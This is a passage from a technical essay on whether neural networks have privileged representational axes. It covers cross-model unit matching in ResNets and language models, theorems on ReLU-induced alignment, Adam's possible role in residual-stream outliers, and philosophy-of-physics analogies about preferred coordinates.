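They applied this to ResNet-20 networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights. The match was best in the native axes and fell steadily as α increased, in both early and late layers. It also fell when they compared ResNet-20 with VGG16, a different architecture, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100.

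ReLU is a plausible cause, as Khosla and Williams suggest. Adam is less likely, since engineers usually train such networks with SGD. But some of the decline could occur without any learning if the activations were recorded after the ReLU. Two units with similar incoming weights also switch off on similar inputs, whereas a rotated mixture of units doesn't switch off at all. Comparing untrained networks in the same way would show how much this effect contributes.

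In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to brains. They found that axes were consistent across individuals, across vision or hearing networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between those networks and the brain systems that handle the same sense.

### Twelve language models

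That work left open whether language models share axes. De Varda and colleagues tested this in the residual stream, where the computation doesn't require the native axes. They compared Pythia-160M, a small model, with twelve others. One was a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed, and the other eleven had a different architecture or size.

To compute their score, they match each unit in one model with the single unit in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly, ignoring sign, across 376 sentences (60% of a set of 627). They then measure each pair's correlation on held-out sentences. This second step is essential because, with 376 sentences and 768 candidate units, chance alone would produce a best correlation of about 0.17.

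A random rotation lowered the average score from 0.27 in the native axes to 0.25, a drop of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The score fell for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models with different seeds matched better than any other pair, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by a similar amount. So the effect isn't limited to models that share an architecture.

An average gap this small could arise if every unit matched slightly better than a random direction would. It could also arise if about 3% of the units had an exact counterpart in the other model and the rest matched no better than random directions, since 0.03 × (1 − 0.25) is about 0.02. Anyone trying to find a particular unit in another model would need to know which is the case, and can't learn this from the average alone.

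Outlier dimensions could also produce a gap without any shared axes, because a rotation would mix them into every coordinate, and every coordinate would then match poorly with anything else. De Varda and colleagues guard against this by standardizing each unit, apparently before rotating.

They also used gradient descent to search for the best-matching rotation, starting from the native axes. It did far better than the native axes for every model, whether the target was another model, brain activity or a set of linguistic features. For the linguistic features, the best rotations reached average correlations between about 0.59 and 0.78, while the native axes had beaten random ones by only 0.02 to 0.05.

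The size of this second gap should be interpreted carefully. The 23 linguistic features consist of 14 labels for whether a sentence or word form is acceptable and nine ratings of word meaning. A model with 768 or more coordinates has more than enough to turn one axis towards each feature, so it is unsurprising that a single rotation did as well on all the features together as separate rotations did. Matching another model is harder because each of its hundreds of units needs a counterpart. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical", which seems fair if the emphasis is on "partially".

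The comparison with brains used recordings from people reading the same 627 sentences in a scanner, collected in two experiments. The scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and the researchers matched each voxel with a single unit of the language model.

| Target | Native axes | After a random rotation | Models with a better native match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 |
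| Voxels, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 | 12 of 12 |
| Voxels, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 | 12 of 12 |

The brain correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even among the most reliable voxels, a voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. A voxel also pools the activity of many thousands of neurons, so matching a voxel doesn't mean matching a single neuron. The second experiment's result became marginal when the researchers required matched pairs to have a positive correlation. They attribute this to GPT-2 XL, whose later layers have a direction on which all units load with the same sign.

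De Varda and colleagues found that a linear readout of linguistic properties depends on fewer coordinates in the native axes than in rotated ones. They suggest that these axes could benefit a model because such sparse readouts reduce interference between features, but they did not test this.

### Sharing grows while the match gets worse

De Varda and colleagues studied when shared axes appear, using checkpoints from Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each of 29 points in training, they compared two models of the same size trained with different random seeds and data orders. The gap between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end it averaged 0.014 and had grown in all five sizes. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens.

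These checkpoints also help explain an apparent contradiction. In the same year that Khosla and Williams reported shared axes in ResNet-20, Brown and colleagues reported that the units of trained ResNet-20 networks match poorly. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, while Khosla and Williams compared native axes with rotated ones, so both findings can be true. For example, two networks might have a match of 0.6 before training, and a match of 0.4 in the native axes and 0.2 in rotated ones after it. Training would then have made the units less alike, but the native axes would still match better than rotated ones.

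The four larger Pythia models showed a similar pattern. Their match in the native axes peaked after 500 to 2,000 training steps, then dropped and only partly recovered. The match in rotated axes followed the same course, while the gap between the two slowly grew. The overall match depends on everything the two models have in common, including geometry and how their variance is distributed, and comparing against the rotated baseline removes most of that. The rotated baseline is therefore better for deciding whether networks share axes, while the untrained baseline is better for deciding whether training makes units more alike.

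Despite their different conclusions, neither of the two 2023 studies found a near-perfect match, so neither supports the idea that training leads every network to the same set of units.

### Why a kink survives a linear map

There is a mathematical reason to expect shared units in layers with elementwise nonlinearities. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish two kinds of alignment between the same layer of two networks, both defined on the values that enter the nonlinearity. The networks are weakly aligned if an invertible linear map plus a constant turns one network's values into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit's value in one network is a multiple of a single unit's value in the other.

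The theorem from the previous section guarantees that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every unit used for the task in the first of those layers has its own match in the other network. A ReLU unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's data and its outgoing weights are not all zero.

Suppose the first network has a layer of two ReLU units, which receive z₁ and z₂, and its next layer computes the sum and difference of their outputs. If z₂ stays at 1 while z₁ increases from −0.5 to 0.5, ReLU(z₁) stays at zero until z₁ reaches zero and then rises. The next layer's rate of change with respect to z₁ therefore jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which creates a kink in its output at z₁ = 0. If we apply a linear map T to that output, the jump becomes T(1, 1). This can't be zero unless T loses information, so the kink stays at z₁ = 0 under any linear map that loses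 none.

Now suppose the second network's ReLU units receive (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which are the same values rotated by 45 degrees. The two networks are weakly aligned at this layer because a rotation is a linear map. The second network has its kinks where z₁ = z₂ and where z₁ = −z₂. With z₂ at 1, these are at z₁ = 1 and z₁ = −1, outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Its next layer therefore changes at a constant rate across that range, and no allowed linear map can turn the first network's bent line into this straight one. To be weakly aligned at the next layer too, the second network would need a unit whose input is a multiple of z₁, so that it is zero exactly where z₁ is zero.

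The multiple can be negative, so matched units need not be active on the same inputs. In the earlier example of two three-unit networks that compute the same function, each unit's input is the negative of its partner's in the other network. These units count as matched under the theorem, although each is active exactly when its partner is not.

The number of units that must match depends on how hard the task is. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and m the smallest number that a network of that architecture can use and still do the task equally well. At least a fraction m/d of the units must match. For example, if a layer has 3,072 units and the task needs at least 2,400 of them, at least 78% must match. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in real networks, partly because larger language models keep improving, but they have not measured it. They suggest doing so by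 pruning units or narrowing layers.

Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned. A second theorem allows for small errors and still guarantees that many units match approximately. But the guarantee includes a constant that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated for any architecture, so it is hard to say whether trained networks are close enough to weak alignment for the theorem to apply. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Imran Thobani and colleagues on networks similar to AlexNet, in which networks from different seeds were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity but less so after it. If the units had matched exactly, the networks would have remained as closely aligned after the nonlinearity.

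Yamins and Nayebi offer a reason why two networks might be weakly aligned in the first place. They prove that weak alignment at the last layer generally spreads backwards through the network, which they call zippering. The proof requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant. Pairs of layers that give the same result from different units, like networks A and B in the four-input task, could be exceptions. In minimal networks, such pairs are either impossible or so rare that randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it could favour these exceptions.

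None of this applies to the residual stream's coordinates, which have no elementwise nonlinearity and therefore no kinks to fix their axes. Yamins and Nayebi extend their results to a transformer's MLP units and, allowing for the freedom inside each head, to its attention heads. For the stream, they predict agreement up to linear maps but no match between individual coordinates, so the small match that De Varda and colleagues found there needs another explanation.

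### From shared axes back to required ones

According to the theorem, networks will share units whose nonlinearity the task uses. This doesn't imply the converse, that a basis is required if networks share it. Rival typewriter makers all adopted the QWERTY layout, for example, although typing doesn't require it.

Models can share axes that their computations don't depend on, and the residual stream is a clear example. A transformer would produce the rotated activations that De Varda and colleagues used for comparison if its residual stream were rotated and its weights adjusted to compensate, as in *QuaRot*. Its outputs would stay the same, but its average match with other models would fall from 0.27 to 0.25.

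A shared optimizer is one possible cause. Developers of language models in this period nearly always used Adam or AdamW, so the 12 models probably share it. Adam treats the native axes differently from other directions, but it contains no information about language, so it can't determine which coordinate responds to plural nouns or to words about taste. Under this explanation, Adam would make features align with the axes, but the features themselves would have to come from the data.

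Zhou and Klindt's experiment without a final ReLU could be a small example of networks sharing axes that their computation doesn't require. Adam may have aligned the units with the factors behind the data. Any two networks aligned that closely with the same factors must also match each other, so the same axes would recur across runs.

De Varda and colleagues suggest a more specific route, in which coordinates of the stream inherit their tuning from MLP units. Each coordinate receives a weighted sum of the outputs of an MLP layer's hidden units. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of these per layer. If they vary independently and by equal amounts, and have weights of similar size, the sum has a correlation of only about 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018 with any one of them. If one weight is ten times as large as the rest, the correlation with that unit rises to

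10 / √(10² + 3,071) ≈ 0.18.

Suppose two models have matching MLP units, and one coordinate in each model gives this extra weight to the same unit. If the other contributions are unrelated, the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.18² ≈ 0.03. That is slightly more than the observed gap of 0.021, so inheritance could matter even if the weights were not very concentrated.

Some evidence supports the first step, that MLP units recur. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that units shared across separately trained GPT-2 models become more common during training, particularly in deeper layers, and that shared units tend to stay shared. Setting their outputs to zero changed the models' predictions, while zeroing all the other MLP units had little effect. The shared axes in Pythia's stream also become more pronounced during training, which fits with inheritance but doesn't establish it.

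Inheritance still needs something, such as the optimizer, to favour the stream's native axes. MLP units need their own axes, but that requirement doesn't tie them to particular coordinates of the stream. If training treated all rotations of the stream alike, the large weights in the example would be no more likely to lie along a native axis than along any other direction. Adam breaks this symmetry by scaling the update to each MLP output weight separately. Separate normalization gains could also break it.

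The match with human brains is compatible with this account even though brains don't run Adam, because the optimizer only has to explain why features lie on the model's axes. If nearby neurons in the brain have similar tuning, voxels will also respond selectively to some features, without Adam playing any role. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, go further, suggesting that learning which adjusts each connection separately could also produce specialized neurons in brains.

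### Which experiment would separate the causes

Robinson and Bonner also come closest to varying the training while keeping the architecture fixed. They used image models to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, then refitted the prediction using only the units with the largest coefficients. In some vision transformers, a small set of native units predicted the responses much better than the same number of randomly rotated units, even though the layers had no nonlinearity at their output. Among models with the same architecture, the effect was stronger in those trained on captioned or unlabelled images than in those trained to classify labelled images.

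Training can determine how specialized units become when the architecture doesn't require any particular axes. But these training methods differ in their data and objectives, and Robinson and Bonner did not test the optimizer's effect. In some models the native units did as well as the principal components. A few outlier dimensions could produce the same result, in which case the specialized units might reflect an already known phenomenon.

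Other evidence from vision transformers is less favourable to shared axes. Yamins and Nayebi cite *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) for a negative finding about individual residual coordinates, as their own theory would predict. If the effect in vision transformers is as small as in language models, it would be easy to miss.

A direct test would train pairs of transformers that differ only in their random seed and repeat this with several optimizers. The models would need Gaussian starting weights and a single normalization gain, because separate gains distinguish the native axes even under SGD. The explanations then make different predictions about the gap between native and rotated axes:

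| Training | Residual stream | MLP units |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Gap | Gap |
| SGD, or Muon for every matrix | No gap | Gap |
| Adam working in rotated axes of the stream | Gap in the rotated axes only | Gap |
| Adam, except for a rotation-equivariant optimizer on the MLP output weights | No gap if the coordinates inherit their tuning from MLP units | Gap |

The second and third rows test whether the optimizer causes the shared axes in the stream. If a gap remained under SGD, the cause would have to be rounding or some overlooked part of the setup. The last row tests how Adam would produce the gap. If the gap remained there, Adam's updates to the embeddings or attention layers would be more likely sources. The MLP column checks the method, because the nonlinearity fixes those axes regardless of the optimizer.

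None of these axis-matching studies compares optimizers in this way, and no such experiment seems to have been published. De Varda and colleagues propose first checking existing models, which takes less compute, to see whether the stream coordinates that match best across models get most of their input from MLP units that also match.

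## Whether either sense makes a basis the network's own

If separately trained models agree on some of their axes, it is natural to think that those axes belong to the models and not just to the people who describe them. A short argument makes this precise:

1. A basis is objectively preferred if facts about the network single it out without any choice by an observer.
2. Some facts about trained networks do single out a basis.
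3. Therefore, some bases are objectively preferred.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but what it means depends on which facts count and on what "the network" refers to.

### Which facts count

Premise 1 is easy to satisfy. The principal components of a layer's activations form a basis, and everyone who computes them from the same data gets the same axes, as long as no two have equal variance. The singular directions of the next weight matrix form another, and the native axes, in which the activations are stored, form a third. These bases generally differ, so if all three count, no single basis is *the* preferred one. A useful claim must also specify what the basis is good for. Principal components capture the most variance with the fewest axes, singular directions show what the next layer amplifies most, and the native axes are the ones in which Adam adjusts the weights.

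The words "without any choice by an observer" make the standard slightly stricter. Principal components depend on a dataset, which someone has to choose. De Varda and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling an axis privileged, and both involve something besides the network. The first is convergence, which means that the axis recurs in other networks or in brains. Convergence requires no notion of meaning, but it is a fact about several systems. The second is content, which means that the axis matches an interpretable feature such as sentiment. Testing for content requires a list of features written by researchers.

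Functional necessity depends less on the observer, because the operations around a layer determine which changes of axes the weights can absorb, whatever features anyone has in mind. The observer still has to decide whether to consider every possible input or only those the network receives, since a ReLU unit's axis isn't required on inputs that never switch the unit off.

### Three meanings of "the network"

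"The network" can mean the function from inputs to outputs, the layered computation that produces this function, or the trained object, including its stored numbers and its history.

A function has no hidden layers, and a lookup table could give the same outputs without containing anything that has axes. Asking whether a basis belongs to a function therefore makes sense only once someone specifies an architecture. For some ReLU networks, the function and architecture together determine the hidden units up to order and scale. They can't determine the axes of an ordinary residual stream, because a rotated copy of the network computes the same function.

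The layered computation includes the intermediate steps but not the coordinates used to describe them. Two networks run the same layered computation if we can translate every activation vector of one into an activation vector of the other so that all the steps still match. A transformer with RMSNorm and its rotated copy meet this condition if we fold the normalization gains into the next weight matrix.

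The trained object includes everything on the disk, and some people would add how it got there.

| Meaning of "the network" | Axes of a ReLU hidden layer | Axes of a residual stream trained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Sometimes determined, given the architecture | Not determined |
| Layered computation | Determined, up to order and positive scale | Not determined |
| Trained object | The stored axes | The stored axes, a few of which have outliers |

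In the 2023 study by Elhage and colleagues, the theory that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary is about the layered computation, while the outliers are a property of trained models.

### Losing the axis labels

Suppose someone rotates a layer's coordinates, rewrites its operations to match so that the layer still works, and then loses the record of the rotation. Could an observer work out the original axes?

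For a ReLU layer, the observer could find the axes from the layer's map alone, by locating its kinks. Only the order of the units would remain unknown. But not every nonlinear layer has recoverable axes. The original axes can't be found from the map of a radial activation function, which is what *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls functions like the symmetric tanh described earlier.

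For the residual stream of a transformer trained with Adam, the observer could look for the rotation that gives the recorded activations the heaviest tails. In the earlier example of a spike of 50 on one of 1,000 noisy coordinates, the search would recover the axis with the spike but not the other 999, because the noise looks the same in every direction.

The method can even pick the wrong axes when there are two outlier dimensions. Suppose two coordinates each have a constant spike of 50. The kurtosis is about 348 in the native axes and 3 in random ones, so the native axes are clearly favoured. But rotating those two coordinates by 45 degrees combines the spikes into one of about 71 and raises the kurtosis to 695. The observer would therefore choose an axis halfway between the original two. If the spikes varied independently from token to token, that variation could reveal the separate axes,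 but most outlier dimensions in large language models keep the same sign, so this mistake is a realistic risk.

The example also shows a gap in premise 2, because a basis can differ from random bases without the evidence singling it out.

The observer could do better if the normalization gains were still a separate step. The gains form a matrix that is diagonal in the native axes, so its eigenvectors, when computed in the unknown axes, are the native axes. If all the gains differ, the observer can recover every axis, up to order and sign. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix would remove this clue without changing the computation. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the special basis of LayerNorm gains to the choice to store them as a diagonal matrix, and note that the activation function does not contribute to it.

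If every part of training treats rotations alike, the observer cannot tell which rotation was lost. By the symmetry argument, every rotation is equally likely, however much structure the stream has.

Functional necessity and statistical preference can therefore both be objective in the weak sense that observers working independently could discover them. But a feature of a network can be discoverable without being part of the computation. Similarly, a historian may be able to tell from the spelling in a manuscript where the scribe learned to write, which is an objective fact about the manuscript but not about the poem it contains.

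### A transformer and its rotated copy

One can test whether statistical preference belongs to the computation by copying a transformer trained with Adam, rotating the copy's residual stream, and adjusting its weights to compensate. Engineers routinely do this with public models, and it removes the heavy tails from the stored coordinates.

In exact arithmetic, the two models have identical attention patterns and MLP activations. Each residual vector in the copy is a rotated version of the corresponding vector in the original, with the same length and the same angles to other vectors. If favouring the native axes were a property of the layered computation, both models would do it. Only the original does, so it must be a property of the stored object.

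The large component is part of the computation, and both models have it. The only difference is that in the copy its direction does not align with a stored coordinate. In the example with two constant spikes, the rotation carries over one large component that points halfway between the two outlier axes, but nothing in the copy distinguishes either axis individually.

A ReLU layer rewritten in rotated coordinates, by contrast, keeps a complete set of axes, although they no longer match the stored coordinates. In both examples, the match with the stored coordinates depends on how the network is stored, but the ReLU layer also has axes that stay the same however it is stored.

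The original transformer and its copy can behave differently when something acts on their stored coordinates. For example, training them further with Adam, rounding their activations to 4 bits or deleting their first coordinate would generally change the two differently. In this sense, the favoured basis depends on both the stored network and the optimizer, number format or researcher's intervention that acts on it.

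If rounding counts as part of what a quantized model computes, the two 4-bit models compute different things. But then the rounding makes the axes necessary, and would do so even if the model had no outliers.

### What the debate in physics adds

Philosophers of physics similarly dispute whether preferred coordinates reveal real structure in the world. North, in *A New Approach to the Relational-Substantival Debate*, takes structure to be whatever all the allowable coordinate systems agree on. She argues that we should generally attribute to the world the structure that its laws presuppose. For example, Newton believed in absolute rest, but his laws have the same form for an observer on a platform and one on a steadily moving train, so North concludes that a world governed by those laws probably has no absolute rest. The laws do distinguish accelerated from unaccelerated motion, so that distinction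 is real.

*Author Meets Critics* (Ruetsche, Baker and colleagues, 2022) discusses how North's later book turns this into two rules: infer the structure that the laws need, and posit no more. If we treat a network's operations as the laws, these rules imply that a residual stream with RMSNorm has lengths and angles but no axes, whereas a ReLU layer does have axes.

A physicist's coordinates have no effect on the planets, but a network's stored coordinates affected its trained weights, because Adam adjusted each weight separately. The comparison with physics therefore fails for the trained network. North's rules can identify the structure the computation uses, but they don't imply that the stored coordinates had no effect on the weights.

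A formula that is simple in one set of coordinates may be just as simple in others, so its simplicity alone doesn't show that those coordinates are preferred. Barrett points out in *Coordinates, Structure, and Classical Mechanics* that Newton's law of motion has the same simple form in any coordinates with straight axes, perpendicular or not. The law therefore presupposes less structure than it does in North's book, which argues that Cartesian coordinates, whose axes are straight and perpendicular, are the preferred ones for this law. It would be easy to make the same mistake with RMSNorm, because its code sums the squares of the stored coordinates. The same formula works in every rotated basis, so it doesn't single out the stored one.

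The phrase "privileged coordinates" is also ambiguous in physics. In *How to Recover Spacetime Structure from Privileged Coordinates*, Gomes, Menon and colleagues (2024) ask whether the privilege belongs to a collection of coordinate systems or to each one in it. The same question applies to premise 1. The residual stream has a privileged collection, made up of all the bases with perpendicular axes of equal scale. In each of these bases, a vector's squared length is proportional to the sum of its squared coordinates, the quantity RMSNorm uses. No basis in the collection is privileged over the others. Wallace (2016), in *Who's afraid of coordinate systems?*, defends coordinate-based physics by treating geometry as the study of what stays the same under a group of symmetries. On that approach, it is normal for a space to have many equally good coordinate systems.

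However, a space's allowed coordinates may not fully determine its structure. In *What Do Privileged Coordinates Tell Us about Structure?*, Barrett and Manchak (2024) show that two spaces can have the same privileged coordinates but different amounts of structure, at least on one natural definition of "privileged". If a space has no symmetries, adding structure leaves its symmetries unchanged. GELU and SiLU are a simpler example of the same limit. They are different activation functions with the same symmetry group, which contains only permutations. We can tell from the group which axes a layer needs, but not what the layer does with them.

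Finally, two equivalent descriptions can differ in how useful they are. In the same exchange with North, David Baker imagines her opponents arguing that some coordinates are more illuminating than others even though they all describe the same thing. This argument could justify studying an Adam-trained transformer in its native axes rather than rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues point out that if the coordinates were fully arbitrary, studying single units would reveal no more than studying random directions. Researchers deciding whether to study single coordinates therefore have good reason to care about statistical preference, even if the computation doesn't need those coordinates.

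### Is history part of the network?

One reply to the rotated-copy argument is that a network's history is part of what it is. Many people value an original painting more than a perfect replica, even though they know the two look the same. Similarly, one could say that the native axes belong to an Adam-trained transformer because they shaped its training.

This view is coherent, but it doesn't make statistical preference the test of which basis belongs to a network. The rotated copy comes from a network trained with Adam but has no outliers on its axes. Conversely, we could train a transformer with SGD and rotate its stream so that the largest component lies on the first coordinate. This network would have an outlier dimension even though it was never trained with Adam. The claim that "the trained object" has a favoured basis is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer to how the network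 was trained or to its current activations.

In the exchange with North, Wayne Myrvold asks whether we can posit spacetime structure that has no role in the laws of motion. North thinks we can if we have other reasons to believe in it, but some philosophers hold that claims about spacetime structure just summarise features of the laws. Applied to networks, their view would mean that the residual stream's computation has no native axes at all. North's view allows such axes, and the training history could be a reason to posit them.

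### Did the designer choose the axes?

Functional necessity may also seem to come from outside the network, because a person chose the activation function. *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces privileged bases mainly to the choice of architecture. According to the post, the data probably doesn't favour a basis beyond the start of the network, and the initialization probably doesn't favour one beyond the start of training.

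But where a property came from doesn't determine what it belongs to. An engineer chooses a bridge's length, and it is still the bridge's length. People also choose the optimizer, so this objection can't distinguish necessity from statistical preference. The difference is that ReLU acts whenever the network runs, while Adam acts only during training.

The objection is right that the location of the axes is arbitrary before training. As *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) explains, the effect of an elementwise function depends on the coordinate system it acts in. A designer could apply ReLU along rotated axes instead. With Gaussian starting weights and a rotation-equivariant optimizer, this would make no difference on average. Training then determines which features go with which axes. The designer didn't choose, for example, that one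 unit would detect curves and another fur.

### Axes without an order or a scale

Strictly speaking, a basis is an ordered list of vectors, each with a definite length. A ReLU layer determines neither the order nor the lengths, so by this standard it doesn't single out a basis. For many purposes this doesn't matter. For example, whether a unit responds to curves doesn't depend on its place in the order or its scale.

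Rescaling matters when we compare units. Suppose two ReLU units have activations of 5 and 2. If we multiply the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the activations become 5 and 20, but the output is unchanged. The layered computation therefore doesn't determine which unit is more active. Kurtosis in a ReLU layer also changes when we rescale individual units. GELU units can't be rescaled this way without changing the output, so their activations are easier to compare.

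### "Prefers" without an aim

"The network prefers its native basis" doesn't make clear what the alternatives are or what produces the preference. A defender of the word "prefers" could say that it doesn't imply any aim, since we say that a loaded die favours six without thinking that it wants anything. But the statement about the die is clearer, because everyone knows it means that the die lands on six more often than on other faces when someone throws it.

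More literal wording avoids the problem. For example, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* describes how an activation function makes certain directions "stand out to the network", which may rearrange its activations in response. A clearer description is that the activation function affects the gradients differently along those directions, so training may move activations towards or away from them. Likewise, we can say that Adam tends to put large values on single coordinates, rather than that a transformer prefers its native axes. These sentences state the cause and make it obvious which experiment would test them.

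### Requiring an effect on behaviour

Guda calls geometry in the residual stream privileged only if it is statistically distinct from the rest of the stream. Guda then argues that one kind of geometry also predicts how a model's behaviour changes under intervention. This suggests a stricter definition that requires privileged geometry to be both statistically distinct and relevant to behaviour.

The geometry is an ordering of directions. Guda first removed the direction associated with the token the model predicts, then sorted the rest by how much the activations vary along them across prompts. In ten models, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within groups of these directions at every step of text generation, without adjusting the weights.

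| Scrambled directions | Average position of the first changed token | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| Next highest variance | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Random | 22.86 | 1.5% |

This ordering passes the rotated-copy test because it rotates along with the stream. In this respect, we have more reason to consider it a property of the computation than we do the alignment of outliers with native axes. But it ranks groups of directions without determining which coordinate axes to use.

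It is also unclear how much the predicted token contributes to the behavioural results. Its direction is about 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance, so projecting it out removes only about 1% of their squared length. The highest-variance group is therefore probably close to what an ordinary principal component analysis would find. Scrambling high-variance directions also tends to move the activation vector further, which could explain why the output changes sooner. Guda acknowledges that the random directions are an imperfect control. A better control would disturb the vector by the same amount in each condition.

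A more general problem is that a basis can meet one requirement without meeting the other. Guda's most destructive rotation, which made 92.3% of outputs fail, acted on part of the low-variance remainder of the stream, the region that was worst at grouping similar prompts. An untrained ReLU layer's pre-activations also fail the statistical requirement, even though the layer's computation depends on its axes.

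Outlier dimensions have the opposite problem, because they meet both requirements for different reasons. They are statistically distinct because their large values lie on single coordinates, and they affect behaviour because those values are large. A definition that required only these two properties would count the native axes as behaviourally relevant, even though the rotated copy, whose large values do not lie on single coordinates, behaves the same. To exclude this case, the definition would also have to require that the behavioural effect depends on the statistical property.
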